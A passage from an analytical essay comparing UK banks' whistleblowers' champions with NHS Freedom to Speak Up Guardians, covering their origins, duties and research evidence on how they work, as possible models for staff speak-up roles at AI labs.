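# Designated speak-up roles in UK financial services and the NHS as models for AI labs

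## Why British banks and hospitals created speak-up roles

The holder of a designated speak-up role makes sure that staff can report wrongdoing or danger at work and that someone acts on the report. Britain has two large-scale versions. Since 2016 the bigger UK banks and insurers have each had to name a whistleblowers' champion, a senior person, normally a non-executive director, who is responsible for the firm's whistleblowing arrangements. In England's National Health Service (NHS), organisations appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who hear concerns directly from staff, make sure those concerns get an answer and report themes to the board.

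The roles came out of two unrelated disasters, a banking crisis and a hospital scandal. Investigators of both found that insiders had seen the problems, but that little of what they knew had reached the boards or led them to act.

### Boards, regulators and the law

A sizeable British company usually has a single board with two kinds of director. Executive directors, such as the chief executive and the finance director, run the organisation day to day, and non-executive directors oversee the managers. Most non-executives work part-time and depend on the executives for much of what they know about the organisation. An NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other NHS services in England, has the same kind of board.

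Two public regulators set and enforce the rules for banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave towards customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether they are financially sound. Hospitals are regulated and inspected by the Care Quality Commission.

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they have come across at work, whether to a manager, a regulator or the press. The main British statute, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, instead uses the term "protected disclosure", which means a report of wrongdoing for which employment law protects the worker from retaliation. Harm a worker suffers for speaking up, from exclusion by colleagues to dismissal, is called detriment, and the worker can seek compensation for it from an employment tribunal, a court for workplace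 disputes. Workers may go to a regulator without telling their employer first, and no contract can take away that right.

Officials in both sectors pointed out weaknesses in this protection in the same month. In *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015), the FCA and PRA observed that the remedy comes only after the event, which may not reassure someone still deciding whether to speak. They also noted that the law arguably doesn't cover self-employed contractors. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the NHS's Freedom to Speak Up Review (2015), wrote that the Act does nothing for a whistleblower whom the next employer declines to hire, and that tribunal rulings often come too late to matter. Compensation also doesn't address the original concern.

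### Banking: the crisis, Libor and the commission

The British government rescued several banks with public money in the financial crisis of 2008. The cash outlay peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. The Libor scandal followed in 2012. Traders at Barclays had been rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate based on what banks reported they would pay to borrow from one another. A vast number of loans and financial contracts depended on it. City AM reported in *Who's who on Andrew Tyrie's committee* that many other banks were soon found to have been involved. In July 2012 Parliament set up a commission of ten members from both Houses, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, to examine the standards and culture of the whole industry.

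The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published *Changing banking for good* in June 2013. It found that hardly anyone had blown the whistle, inside the banks or outside them, even over Libor, where the misconduct had been blatant and prolonged. The commissioners wrote that they were "shocked" at how many people had turned a blind eye. They also found that some of the executives who best understood the risks their banks were taking had no access to the board or lacked the standing to speak up. Many non-executive directors, including eminent ones, had failed to challenge the managers. When things went wrong, top bankers escaped blame by pleading ignorance or by pointing out that the decision had been collective.

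That last finding shaped the remedy. The commission wanted every key responsibility in a bank assigned to a named individual, so that nobody could later claim it had belonged to someone else. This proposal became the Senior Managers Regime, under which named people in financial firms need the regulators' approval and answer personally for set responsibilities. The commission wanted whistleblowing to be one of these, with a non-executive director, preferably the chairman, answering for the firm's procedures and for what happened to the people who used them. It suggested, for example, that the director might have to approve any disciplinary action against a whistleblower and any change to their pay or role. If the whistleblower later complained of detriment, that director would have to satisfy the regulator that the firm had behaved properly.

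They also wanted banks to give staff a way to voice discomfort about a product or practice without alleging wrongdoing. If such concerns built up in one area, they expected the same director to make sure somebody acted.

Banks whose governance looked exemplary on paper had failed too, and the commission warned that changes to the structure and procedures of boards would not have prevented the last crisis and would not prevent the next one. It presented its proposals as a package that might change the culture of boards.

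The title "whistleblowers' champion" appeared in draft rules that the FCA and PRA put out for consultation in February 2015. At the time, most firms had no legal duty to have whistleblowing arrangements, but many had them anyway, and their quality varied. The regulators took up the commission's idea of a responsible non-executive but rejected its proposal that employment contracts should refer to a duty to report wrongdoing. They argued that such a duty could leave staff feeling that they would be penalised whatever they did, and that nervous employees might protect themselves by filing so many reports of little value that the whistleblowing service could no longer cope.

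The draft drew fifty responses. Most of those who commented on the champion supported the idea, though a sizeable minority thought existing oversight was enough. Many objected that the draft gave a non-executive tasks that belong to management. The FCA (2015) accepted this objection in its policy statement that October and narrowed the role in the final rules. The rules covered banks, building societies and credit unions with assets of £250 million or more, the largest investment firms, and most insurers. They were non-binding guidance for every other firm the FCA regulated. Firms had to appoint a champion by 7 March 2016, the day the Senior Managers Regime began, and comply with the remaining rules by 7 September 2016. The champion was to oversee preparations during those six months.

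### Mid Staffordshire: what happened to staff who spoke

The NHS role originated in failures at one hospital. Between 2005 and 2008, patients at the main hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands, received care that the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) called appalling. During those years the trust's board was busy pursuing "foundation" status, which gives a trust more freedom from central government, and won it. None of the many outside bodies that scrutinised the trust grasped how bad the care was. The failings came to light partly through the hospital's death rates but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. Robert Francis led a first inquiry, which reported in 2010, and then the full public inquiry, which reported in February 2013.

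The Stafford trust had already adopted a series of whistleblowing policies that promised staff support and, where possible, confidentiality. For part of the period it also had an executive director responsible for whistleblowing, who was the first point of contact in five or six cases. Before taking on that role, he had commissioned a report after a whistleblower came forward. The report was highly critical, but Francis found no evidence that the whistleblower received any support.

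Helene Donnelly, a staff nurse in an accident and emergency department, saw repeated poor practice, some of it fraudulent. She filed incident forms but heard nothing back, and for a while she was too afraid to go further. When she made a formal complaint, the first response was encouraging. But investigators left obvious interview invitations in nurses' pigeonholes, and witnesses had to leave their shifts in front of colleagues to attend. The senior nurses she had complained about returned to the department, where the director of operations, apparently unaware of the investigation, publicly called them the "A-team". Colleagues threatened Donnelly. One followed her into the staff toilet, locked the door and demanded to know whether Donnelly was going to say anything about her. Donnelly was afraid to walk to her car after night shifts, so a parent or her husband had to collect her. Her union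 official advised her to keep her head down. She later discovered that he was also helping the nurses she had reported. She left within months, and former colleagues told her that her experience had put them off raising their own concerns.

Doctors who raised concerns fared little better. One consultant, Dr Daggett, reported problems to senior managers from 2001 to 2008 and beyond, and met what the inquiry called apparent indifference. He said the four or five consultants who tended to complain had a reputation as "naughty boys". Another, Dr Pradip Singh, told the inquiry that he would have lost his job if he had gone outside the hospital. The trust suspended him in 2009 after an incident in which he complained that no nurse had accompanied his ward round, and a new medical director reinstated him with an apology. Singh believed managers were punishing him for his earlier complaints. Francis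 could not confirm this on the evidence, but he recognised a pattern he had seen too often, in which managers address the complainant's behaviour before the risk to patients.

Dr Turner, a trainee new to the trust, raised his concerns about the emergency department with anyone he could think of, including the national regulator at the time, but he suffered no reprisals and later became a consultant. Retaliation was not certain at Stafford, but staff who had seen how Donnelly was treated had good reason to expect it.

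Francis put the main blame on the board, which had not listened enough to patients or staff. He thought no system would make it easy to raise a concern that the people in charge do not accept, and that the answer lay more in culture than in better legislation. Dame Christine Beasley, England's former chief nursing officer, gave evidence that whistleblowers did not have enough individual support. Two years later, the need for that support became the basis of the guardian role.

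### The 2015 review and the guardians

Unease about the treatment of NHS whistleblowers continued after the inquiry, and Francis went on to lead the Freedom to Speak Up Review, which he published in February 2015. More than 600 individuals and 43 organisations wrote to him, over 19,500 people answered staff surveys, and his team met more than 300 others. The great majority of those who wrote described bad experiences. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond to an open invitation, and Francis had no remit to establish the facts of individual cases. Employers also told him that some staff raise concerns to head off action over their own poor performance. Francis accepted that this may happen, but replied that a concern about patient safety can be valid whatever the motive. He based his conclusion on how consistent the accounts were and how many were recent. In the 2013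 NHS staff survey, a less partial source, only 72% of respondents were confident that it was safe to raise a concern.

Staff stayed silent mainly because they feared for their careers and thought nothing would change. In written accounts, people also repeatedly complained that they had nobody to turn to, before or after speaking up. Those who had good experiences often said they had felt supported throughout.

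Some trusts had already created a post to help staff raise concerns, under titles such as "cultural ambassador" or "patient safety ombudsman". The holder gave staff impartial advice, could approach anyone up to the chief executive, and could check that managers dealt with the safety issue and that the person who raised it faced no reprisals. Francis proposed that NHS organisations adopt the role under one title, Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, so that staff who changed employer would know whom to look for. He did not make it compulsory, because he thought boards should decide what suited them, but he insisted that every organisation needed someone whom staff recognised as independent, with expertise, the authority to speak to anyone inside or outside the trust, and time set aside for the work.

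Francis also saw that no outside body would normally review a trust's behaviour if it mishandled a concern or mistreated the person who raised it. Workers' only recourse was a tribunal, and most did not want to sue. He proposed an independent national officer who would review how trusts had handled cases, advise trusts or their regulators on what to put right, and support the guardians. He did not want a new agency to take investigations away from trusts.

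The government went further than Francis on the first point. In July 2015 the Department of Health's *Learning not blaming* (2015) endorsed a guardian in every NHS organisation, who would be "a genuinely independent figure" but appointed by the chief executive. The department placed the national officer inside the Care Quality Commission. That post became the National Guardian, whose office supported the network of local guardians until the office closed at the end of June 2026. The office's last *Annual Report* (2026) counted more than 1,500 guardians across the NHS, independent providers, hospices and national bodies. The NHS Standard Contract still requires the local role in 2026/27.

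The two roles differ because the banking commissioners and Francis diagnosed different problems. The commissioners saw firms in which no one at the top could be held accountable, so they looked for a director to hold responsible. Francis had listened to hundreds of people who had faced their employers alone, and he wanted people in that position to have someone to go to. Each role leaves part of the other problem unsolved. A frightened trader may never contact the bank's accountable champion, and a hospital board may ignore reports from a guardian whom staff trust.

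### The same gap at AI labs

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are open to the same failure. The first person to notice a danger is likely to be fairly junior, such as an engineer who gets an alarming result from a safety test, or a researcher who knows that a check was cut short to meet a launch date. The directors meet only from time to time, and most of what they learn about the models comes from executives who are also responsible for the launch and the revenue that depends on it. If a manager decides that the engineer's result is noise, or can wait, the board may never hear of it, and the engineer is left with much the same choice that Donnelly had.

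## Setting the duties: overseeing the system or hearing staff in person

An organisation that sets up a speak-up role must first decide what the holder will do. A whistleblowers' champion could do everything the FCA asks without talking to a whistleblower all year, but an NHS guardian who did the same would be failing at the job. The financial regulators settled on the champion's duties after firms objected to a more hands-on role. The NHS left much of the guardian's role undefined, and guardians worked out the rest in practice.

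### What the champion answers for

The FCA Handbook, the regulator's rulebook, mixes binding rules with guidance, and only one binding sentence sets out what a champion does. That sentence, in *SYSC 18.4 The whistleblowers' champion*, requires a firm to give its champion responsibility for "ensuring and overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of its whistleblowing policies and procedures, including those meant to protect whistleblowers from victimisation.

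SYSC 18.4 doesn't define those three qualities. A reasonable reading is that the procedures should work as the firm has told staff they will, that people facing an accusation should not control how it is handled, and that concerns should lead to action when action is needed.

The rest is guidance. The champion should have enough authority, independence, information and resources to do the job, including training and independent legal advice. Separate lawyers are needed because the firm's lawyers may be defending the firm against the person whose treatment the champion is checking. The champion does not have to handle cases day to day and may be based anywhere. A firm without non-executive directors need not appoint one for this purpose.

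The neighbouring rules, in the FCA's *SYSC 18.3 Internal arrangements*, describe the system that the champion oversees. As the FCA made them in 2015, a firm must:

- accept concerns through several means of communication, including from people who ask for confidentiality or give no name
- assess concerns and pass them up where appropriate, if necessary to the FCA or PRA
- take reasonable measures to stop anyone under its control from victimising a whistleblower
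- give the whistleblower feedback where this is "feasible and appropriate"
- keep records of concerns, of what it did about them and of the outcome
- report to its board at least once a year on how well the arrangements work, without exposing individual whistleblowers
- tell the FCA promptly if it fights and loses a tribunal case over retaliation against a whistleblower
- train its UK staff, their managers and the people who run the arrangements.

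These duties fall on the firm, and the champion's job is to see that it meets them. The FCA also warned that it would treat evidence of detriment to a whistleblower seriously, and that such evidence could put in doubt whether the firm or the people involved were fit to work in the industry.

The arrangements must accept any "reportable concern", the FCA's term for anything that could be the subject of a protected disclosure, a breach of the firm's own policies, or behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances. Anyone can raise one, including a contractor or a competitor's employee. Protected disclosures are a narrower, statutory category. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to health and safety, damage to the environment, or a cover-up of any of these. An employee who reports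 that colleagues skipped an internal check may therefore be raising a reportable concern without making a protected disclosure. The FCA's wider definition would suit an AI lab, because breaking a safety commitment may breach company policy but not the law.

Thirty of the 35 people and organisations that commented on this broad scope in 2015 supported it. Critics feared that trivial complaints would drown out serious ones, and that firms would encourage reports from people whom the law did not protect. The FCA judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. It accepted that staff grievances and customer complaints usually belong in other channels, but it wanted the whistleblowing route available as a last resort when those had failed.

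The FCA has since updated the cross-references in SYSC 18.4 but left the champion's responsibility unchanged. In June 2026 the FCA still required firms to give feedback, keep records and report to the board each year. Firms must also tell staff, in the employee handbook or its equivalent, that they may go to the regulators before, after or at the same time as reporting internally. By August 2026 the FCA also applied this requirement to foreign banks with UK-based employees. The 2015 rules had not covered those banks' UK branches.

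### How consultation narrowed the champion's role

The FCA and PRA had first proposed a role with more duties and more direct contact with staff. Their February 2015 draft made the champion responsible for the procedures and for "ensuring staff who raise concerns are protected from detrimental treatment". They suggested that the champion in a small firm might receive reports personally, track their progress, tell whistleblowers what had happened and review settlement agreements, the contracts in which workers give up legal claims against an employer. In a large firm, a specialist unit would do the daily work, but staff with concerns could still approach the champion. The champion would also present the annual report to the board and notify the FCA of lost tribunal cases.

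That October, the FCA reported that 44 respondents had commented on the role. Twenty-eight favoured it, five opposed it and the others offered comments. Many of the opponents argued that the whole board should oversee whistleblowing, as the UK's Corporate Governance Code provided, and that other senior managers might pay less attention to it once one person had the job. Others thought a champion would be too remote to reassure whistleblowers.

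The FCA kept the whistleblowers' champion role without directly answering the argument about collective responsibility, though the Senior Managers Regime was already based on the opposite view, that individuals should be accountable.

A more common complaint was that writing reports and notifying regulators were managers' tasks. Several respondents pointed out that non-executives already had heavy workloads. The annual report also created a conflict of interest, because it might comment on the champion's own performance. In response, the FCA made the role "entirely non-executive". Managers now handle the annual report and the tribunal notifications, and the champion oversees both.

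Several respondents also said it was unrealistic to expect the champion in a large firm to take direct approaches from whistleblowers, and warned of conflicts of interest. The FCA removed that expectation too. A whistleblower may still write to the champion, who then has to consider what to do about it.

Keeping an overseer out of casework makes sense, because a director who has helped to handle a case is badly placed to judge later whether the firm handled it well. But this is a weaker reason for dropping the expectation that staff can reach the champion at all, since a director can listen to someone and pass the matter on. Opponents had complained that the champion would be remote, and dropping this expectation made the champion more remote.

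Several respondents also objected to the title "whistleblowers' champion", because the holder would check the arrangements and not act as an advocate for whistleblowers. They suggested "whistleblowing champion". The FCA kept its term but allowed firms to use another internally. The objection was reasonable, because a frightened employee who reads the official title could easily expect an ally.

The draft would also have required firms to track what happened to whistleblowers after they spoke up. Eight respondents objected that this duty had no clear end, because detriment takes many forms and can come long afterwards. They also said that some whistleblowers would not want anyone following their careers, and that tracking might reveal who they were. Respondents suggested that firms could instead contact a sample of whistleblowers, or invite them to come forward if they suffered detriment.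 The FCA accepted the objections and deleted the reference to monitoring, but did not adopt either suggestion.

This deletion matters more because the FCA also changed the champion's responsibility. The draft made the champion responsible for ensuring that staff were protected, whereas the final rule covers the effectiveness of the policies intended to protect them. A champion still has to answer for policies that don't work, but the FCA no longer specifies any check that would show whether they do. If managers quietly pass over a whistleblower for promotion a year later, the champion may never find out.

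Tribunal cases fill only part of this gap. A firm has to notify the FCA when it contests a claim and loses. Several respondents warned that this would encourage firms to settle early, and proposed that firms report settlements too. The FCA limited the rule to lost cases, so it doesn't require a firm to report that it paid a whistleblower to drop a claim. The FCA did ban some terms that firms had been putting into settlements. Firms may not ask workers to declare whether they have made a protected disclosure, or to state that they know of nothing that could form the basis of one.

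The FCA let each firm decide what to put in the annual report, after eight respondents doubted its suggestions, particularly the data on whistleblowers. It also did not require firms to publish the report, because the regulators thought that public reports would be less frank and might discourage people from coming forward. How much a board learns from the report therefore depends largely on the managers who prepare it and the champion who oversees them.

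The other question was which department should run the system. In the draft, the regulators advised against human resources, because staff might fear that a report would end up on their employment record. They suggested that internal audit might be better placed. Respondents were divided, and one pointed out that auditors who help run the arrangements cannot credibly audit them. The final rules contain no guidance on which department to choose.

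### What a guardian does

The NHS Standard Contract, under which NHS bodies buy care from hospitals and other providers, makes the guardian compulsory. A job description and national guidance set out the work in detail. The National Guardian's Office wrote the original job description and called it "universal" because the office thought its principles could apply to a guardian in any organisation.

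NHS England (which leads the health service nationally) and the National Guardian's Office divided most of the guardian's work into two parts in *A guide for leaders in the NHS* (2022). In the reactive part, which begins when a worker comes forward, the guardian holds the first conversation, records the case, follows it up and reports back to the worker. In the proactive part, the guardian looks for what stops people from speaking up, publicises the role, makes sure staff get training, and supports and challenges senior leaders, including through regular reports to the board. Guardians also had duties to the national office, such as sending it data every quarter and comparing their own organisation with its published case reviews.

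The National Guardian's Office's *Strengthening our foundations* (2025) reported that employers defined, resourced and recognised the guardian role inconsistently, which could leave guardians confused or isolated. The office therefore reviewed the job description and published a framework for leaders, a role specification and four sample job descriptions. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support*, the guidance in force since the office closed, still directs employers to this framework.

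At its shortest, the National Guardian's Office's *Being a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian* defines the job as ensuring that people who speak up are thanked, get a response to the issue and are told what the organisation did. Managers have to provide the response itself. Staff can raise a very wide range of subjects. In *Developing a network of Freedom to Speak Up Guardians to support workers* (2021), Henrietta Hughes, then the National Guardian, invited them to raise anything that gets in the way of great care.

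A guardian needs access to the organisation's most senior leaders to carry out these duties. Under the role description at the NHS Counter Fraud Authority, which tackles fraud against the health service, the guardian meets the chief executive regularly and presents reports in person on the number and types of cases, the barriers to speaking up and the lessons to learn. In NHS Jobs' *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian* (2025), an advertisement for a full-time guardian in London, the employer asked for open working relationships with the chief executive and non-executive directors, and promised direct access to senior leaders as required. Presenting in person is a useful safeguard because managers may soften a written report before it reaches the board, which is harder to do when the guardian is there to answer questions.

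The 2022 guide also gave two senior people duties towards the guardian. An executive lead is accountable for recruiting the guardian fairly, ensuring the guardian has the capacity to do the work, and evaluating the arrangements. A non-executive lead supports the guardian, checks that investigations are rigorous, helps escalate stalled issues, and challenges the most senior people about their own conduct.

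The non-executive lead is the closest NHS counterpart to the champion, although the guide describes the role mainly as supporting the guardian. The Senior Managers Regime covers only financial firms, so the non-executive lead lacks the personal regulatory responsibility of a bank's champion. A hospital has three people doing work that the FCA's rules divide between a champion and whatever unit the firm chooses to set up.

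Some administrative duties moved from guardians and the national office to employers in July 2026, but the duties towards staff did not change. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* made trusts, rather than their guardians, accountable for submitting anonymised case data. Employers must also publish their guardian's name and contact details and make sure that a new guardian completes the foundation training before starting.

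### One concern in a bank and in a hospital

Suppose an employee discovers that colleagues are signing off checks they haven't done. In a bank, these are checks that borrowers can afford their loans, and in a hospital, they are overnight observations of patients.

The bank employee can tell a manager, use the firm's whistleblowing line or go straight to the FCA. An in-house unit or an outside contractor may run the line, but the firm stays responsible for it. The employee can ask for confidentiality or withhold their name. Anonymous reports are harder to follow up, so the FCA and PRA suggested that the caller could agree a time to ring again.

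The unit's staff then assess how serious the report is. The bank does not have to investigate every concern, but the FCA expects it to give each one due consideration and to record that it did. If the unit takes this one further, it will probably ask internal audit, compliance or an outside firm to look into the loan checks. The FCA leaves the choice of investigator to the bank, which has to manage any conflict of interest. For example, the head of lending should not run the inquiry if the missing checks helped the department meet its sales targets.

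When the inquiry ends, the bank should give the employee feedback if it considers that feasible and appropriate. The bank records the outcome. Within a year the board receives its report on the whole system, which may include this case only as part of a total.

The champion may not hear of the case before then. If they do, they can ask for the file, take independent legal advice, press for changes to the procedures and raise the matter with the other directors. But SYSC 18.4 gives them no express power to order an investigation, overturn its findings or stop a dismissal. Unless the bank's own procedures go further, the champion has to persuade the managers or the board to do these things. The banking commission had suggested giving the champion the power to approve any disciplinary action against a whistleblower, but the regulators did not write it into the rules.

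In the hospital, a nurse can go to the guardian in person. The trust's website lists the guardian's contact details, so the nurse can also get in touch from home, as can former staff. At the first meeting the guardian thanks the nurse, listens, explains the possible routes and agrees what to keep confidential. But Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Uncovering, creating or constructing problems?*, quoted one guardian who could not protect a person's anonymity if the matter was serious or criminal. The nurse needs to know this before giving details, since missed observations may well be serious enough to lose that protection.

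The guardian has to record the case. If patients may be in danger that night, the concern must quickly reach someone who can act. The 2022 guide advised organisations to agree procedures for this with their managers in advance. If the danger is not immediate, the guardian and the nurse have time to work out what the problem is and who should deal with it.

Managers then investigate the concern, as they would in the bank. One guardian told Martin and colleagues, "I'm not supposed to investigate; I'm supposed to give things to people." The guardian still tracks the case, however. A director of nursing told the researchers that her trust's guardian followed concerns through the whole process and told her when a response was inadequate or had not come.

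If managers still do nothing, NHS England encourages the guardian to turn to the executive and non-executive leads and then to the board, including its chair or senior independent director. The senior independent director is a non-executive who can hear concerns about the chair. The guardian can also go outside the trust, to NHS England or the Care Quality Commission. At every stage the guardian can demand attention, but someone else has to change the ward's staffing or discipline the people who falsified the records.

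The nurse should then hear, from or through the guardian, what action followed. The National Guardian's Office's *Recruitment framework* also told guardians to ask for feedback, including how people felt the process had gone. Guardians record whether people believe they have suffered for speaking up. In 2023/24 they reported 1,285 such cases, 4% of the total. The figure depends on what workers are willing to tell a guardian, and some will suffer detriment long after their case has closed. Still, NHS employers have a count that the FCA chose not to require. Andy Noble, the head of speaking up at NatWest, a large British bank, helped the office write its guidance on detriment, so the sectors have shared some ideas. A guardian who learns of retaliation can report it and ask the trust to assess the risk to the worker, but cannot punish the manager responsible.

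Finally, the guardian reports to the board on themes, without identifying the nurse. The 2022 guide recommended comparing these themes with other information, such as patient complaints, staff sickness rates and the reasons people give for leaving. A single report of missed observations that might look minor in a list of cases looks more serious if the same ward also has rising staff sickness and several recent resignations. The guide also told leaders to ask why some departments produce no concerns at all.

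### Vague concerns and personnel disputes

The nurse's concern is easy to handle because she knows what she has seen and why it is wrong, but many people who approach guardians lack that clarity. Neither Francis's review nor the government had specified in detail how the role should work, and Martin and colleagues set out to learn what it had become in practice.

The researchers interviewed 51 people by telephone between July 2017 and January 2018, when many guardians had been in post for about a year. To find interviewees, they approached 35 randomly selected trusts and four more that had been in trouble over openness, and asked participants to suggest other people. Thirty-eight interviewees worked for the NHS, including ten guardians, most of whom fitted the role around another job. The other 13 included policymakers, regulators and people from charities.

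Managers tended to want a narrow role. They already had many complaints channels, often badly coordinated, and worried that the guardian would duplicate them or tempt staff to bypass their line managers. They thought a guardian should direct people to the right channel and step in when the normal ones had failed. One associate director of governance wondered whether full-time guardians were "touting for business". A regulator's representative thought the role would be useful as long as guardians weren't "zealots" looking for problems that did not exist.

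Few of the concerns staff raised were the kind the policy had anticipated. Several guardians said that most people came about their own employment or conflict with colleagues. One had heard nothing that counted as whistleblowing. The researchers cite national figures from 2017 that showed a similar pattern, with 45% of cases including an element of bullying or harassment and 32% an element of patient safety or quality. A chief nurse said that staff had not so far taken their real safety worries to the guardian.

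These accounts support the managers' fear that the role would absorb personnel disputes. Such cases take up a part-time guardian's limited time. They can also lead staff to see the guardian as the person to visit when they have fallen out with their boss. A director at an ambulance trust complained that most of the reports there should have gone elsewhere.

Guardians replied that they often could not identify those cases at first. A complaint about a manager might reveal that the manager was stopping staff from doing their jobs properly, which affected patients. Other concerns were too complicated or sensitive for any existing procedure. One guardian said these came from "the too-difficult box". Another argued that big scandals often begin with odd cases that fit no category.

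In one case, a woman who worked across several wards told a guardian that something was badly wrong and singled out one ward. She had no specific allegation to send to an investigator. The guardian went to see the ward's matron, who was defensive at first. They talked for well over an hour, and by the end the matron said that nobody else had listened to her concerns or those of her staff. A guardian who only redirected people would probably not have heard those concerns. The guardian acknowledged that, strictly speaking, she had gone beyond her job.

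Martin and colleagues concluded that guardians were most useful when they helped people make sense of half-formed worries, and that limiting them to clear-cut safety concerns would waste much of the role's potential. Guardians need to be close to the staff to do this work. One knew most of the ward staff by name and had many conversations in corridors. Another doubted that a low-paid worker or a volunteer would ever approach a non-executive from outside the trust. These accounts give another reason not to rely on a champion alone, although the same guardians accepted that independence matters more when the wrongdoing is serious and obvious.

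The evidence is early and includes few results. The study included only ten guardians, and its participants volunteered and had an interest in openness. Guardians and managers also had reason to favour their own accounts, since guardians were describing the worth of their own work and managers were defending the channels they ran. The interviews don't show how many personnel disputes concealed a danger to patients, or whether the ward in the example improved. The researchers called the guardian's value to whistleblowers in the narrow sense "as yet unproven".

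They also contrasted hospitals with banking, where fraud and bribery may be hard to detect but people recognise them as wrong once they come to light. Harm in hospitals more often comes from decisions made in good faith under pressure, or from standards that slipped gradually. An AI lab can expect both kinds of concern. A falsified test result is like fraud. A researcher who feels that a safety test was too easy, or that the team has got used to explaining away odd results, is closer to the woman who visited the wards. That researcher needs to talk to someone who understands the work, and couldn't raise the concern if the role covered only clear breaches of policy.

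The sensible answer to the managers' objection is to sort cases only after the first conversation. The holder can then pass ordinary employment disputes to human resources or a union, while keeping enough of a record to notice when several come from the same team. This is compatible with the FCA's approach, which sends grievances elsewhere but lets staff return to the whistleblowing route if the other route fails.

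### The two mandates side by side

The table sets out what each role involves under the national rules and guidance. An individual bank or trust can give the holder more.

| | Whistleblowers' champion | Freedom to Speak Up Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | FCA rules; in banks, a personal responsibility under the Senior Managers Regime | NHS Standard Contract, with national guidance and a recruitment framework |
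| Main duty | Ensure and oversee the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's arrangements | Hear concerns, see that managers respond and work to remove barriers to speaking up |
| Contact with staff | Optional; other people normally run the reporting line | Central to the job |
| Concerns covered | Breaches of law or of the firm's policies, and conduct that harms the firm | Anything that gets in the way of good care |
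| Investigation | Managers, auditors or outsiders whom the firm chooses | Managers, with the guardian following up |
| Feedback to the person | The firm gives it where feasible and appropriate | The guardian makes sure that the person receives it |
| Retaliation | Oversees the protective policies; no specific duty to monitor individuals | Records and reports cases that workers disclose |
| Report to the board | Oversees a report at least once a year | Reports regularly, normally in person |
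| Can do without permission | Examine the arrangements, take legal advice, raise problems with the board | Speak to anyone, choose whom to alert, chase a response, go to the board or a regulator |
| Can only ask for | A new investigation, a different finding, a halt to disciplinary action | An investigation, a remedy for the problem, action against a manager who retaliates |

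## Choosing the person and securing time and independence

Banks and NHS trusts each choose the person who will scrutinise them, called a champion in a bank and a guardian in a trust. The trust also decides how many hours the guardian gets, who manages them and whether they get a budget. Many trusts made these decisions in a hurry, and researchers later described the results in detail, but there is much less evidence on banks.

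### The main study of guardians

*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how guardians do their job. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, paid for the study.

The researchers began collecting data in October 2018, two years after trusts were first required to have a guardian. They contacted 255 guardians and interviewed 87 by telephone, 64 from acute trusts, which run general hospitals, and 23 from mental health trusts. They then spent three months in each of six trusts. They watched guardians at work for about 240 hours and interviewed 109 people, including chief executives, union representatives and staff who had spoken up. They also spoke to seven people who had helped to set up or oversee the scheme nationally, or who followed it from unions and campaign groups.

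All six trusts in the case studies volunteered, and seven others showed interest but did not take part. The Care Quality Commission had rated five of the six good or outstanding. A trust that neglects its guardian is probably less willing to let researchers watch, so the case studies may show the role in better than average conditions. Jones and colleagues also warned that interviewees might have given the answers they thought acceptable.

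### Open competition or a personal approach

Of the 87 guardians, 54 had won the job in a formal competition that ended with an interview. The other 33 got it informally, often after a senior manager or board member approached them. Some already handled patient complaints or staff liaison, and managers thought they suited the role. One new director of nursing learned on her second day that she was also the guardian. None of the people who got the role by surprise were given any time to do it.

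For its *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian Survey 2017* (2017), the National Guardian's Office emailed 493 addresses and received 234 replies, some from the volunteers who support guardians. Sixty per cent of respondents had volunteered or been approached or nominated, and only 56% of that group had also had an interview. The office recommended a fair and open process, and told senior leaders to make sure that staff had confidence in the person's integrity and independence. It knew of trusts that had held staff elections.

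A few trusts asked their staff what kind of guardian they wanted. According to Jones and colleagues, staff always chose a full-time post with an external advertisement and a formal interview, and an outsider got the job every time. The researchers did not say how many trusts did this. The preference makes sense, because an outsider owes no favours to the current managers and has no history with the people staff might complain about.

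Informal selection also tends to favour people who resemble those already in charge. Ninety-one per cent of the 2017 respondents were white, and Jones and colleagues warned that closed recruitment disadvantages ethnic minority candidates.

A closed process can still produce a capable guardian. At a small mental health trust, which the researchers gave the pseudonym Olympia, a senior manager and former director of human resources told the trust's leaders about the role, wrote the job specification and then got the job. The trust interviewed one other person. The hours and pay grade matched what she already had or wanted. Staff who used the service described her as supportive, and she kept a spreadsheet in which every concern stayed open until somebody had dealt with it. But the trust had designed the job around her availability and skills, and the researchers saw little sign that its leaders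 had asked what staff needed. Other employees had no way of knowing whether the leaders had picked her for her judgement or because they were comfortable with her.

An organisation can avoid this doubt with little effort by advertising the post and putting staff and a non-executive on the panel. The chief executive should not make the final decision alone, since the person appointed may have to report a concern about the chief executive.

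### Full time or added to another job

Only 11 of the 87 guardians worked full time in the role. Forty-four had a day a week or less for it, and some of these had no allotted time at all. Fifty-nine did the work alongside another job, such as nursing, physiotherapy or human resources, while 28 had no other post in the trust. Jones and colleagues found it striking that most trusts, given a free choice, had invested so little in the role. Many boards had badly misjudged the demand. Senior managers told one guardian to expect one or two concerns a year, but the real number was "very different".

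Even so, 52 of the 87 said they could fully or mostly meet the requirements of the role in the time they had. That was true of 24 of the 44 guardians with a day or less, and of 12 of the 15 with four or five days. The researchers treated these answers with caution, because people may be reluctant to admit that they can't do their job. Some guardians with little time worked unpaid overtime, and others took hours from their main job, so colleagues had to cover for them. One guardian said, "I end up doing two jobs badly", and another was resigning from the role because her clinical work had to come first.

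Guardians who ran short of time dealt with the people who came to them and dropped nearly everything else, including visiting wards, publicising the role and comparing concerns with other data. One guardian with no allotted time chose not to advertise the service because she could not have handled the response.

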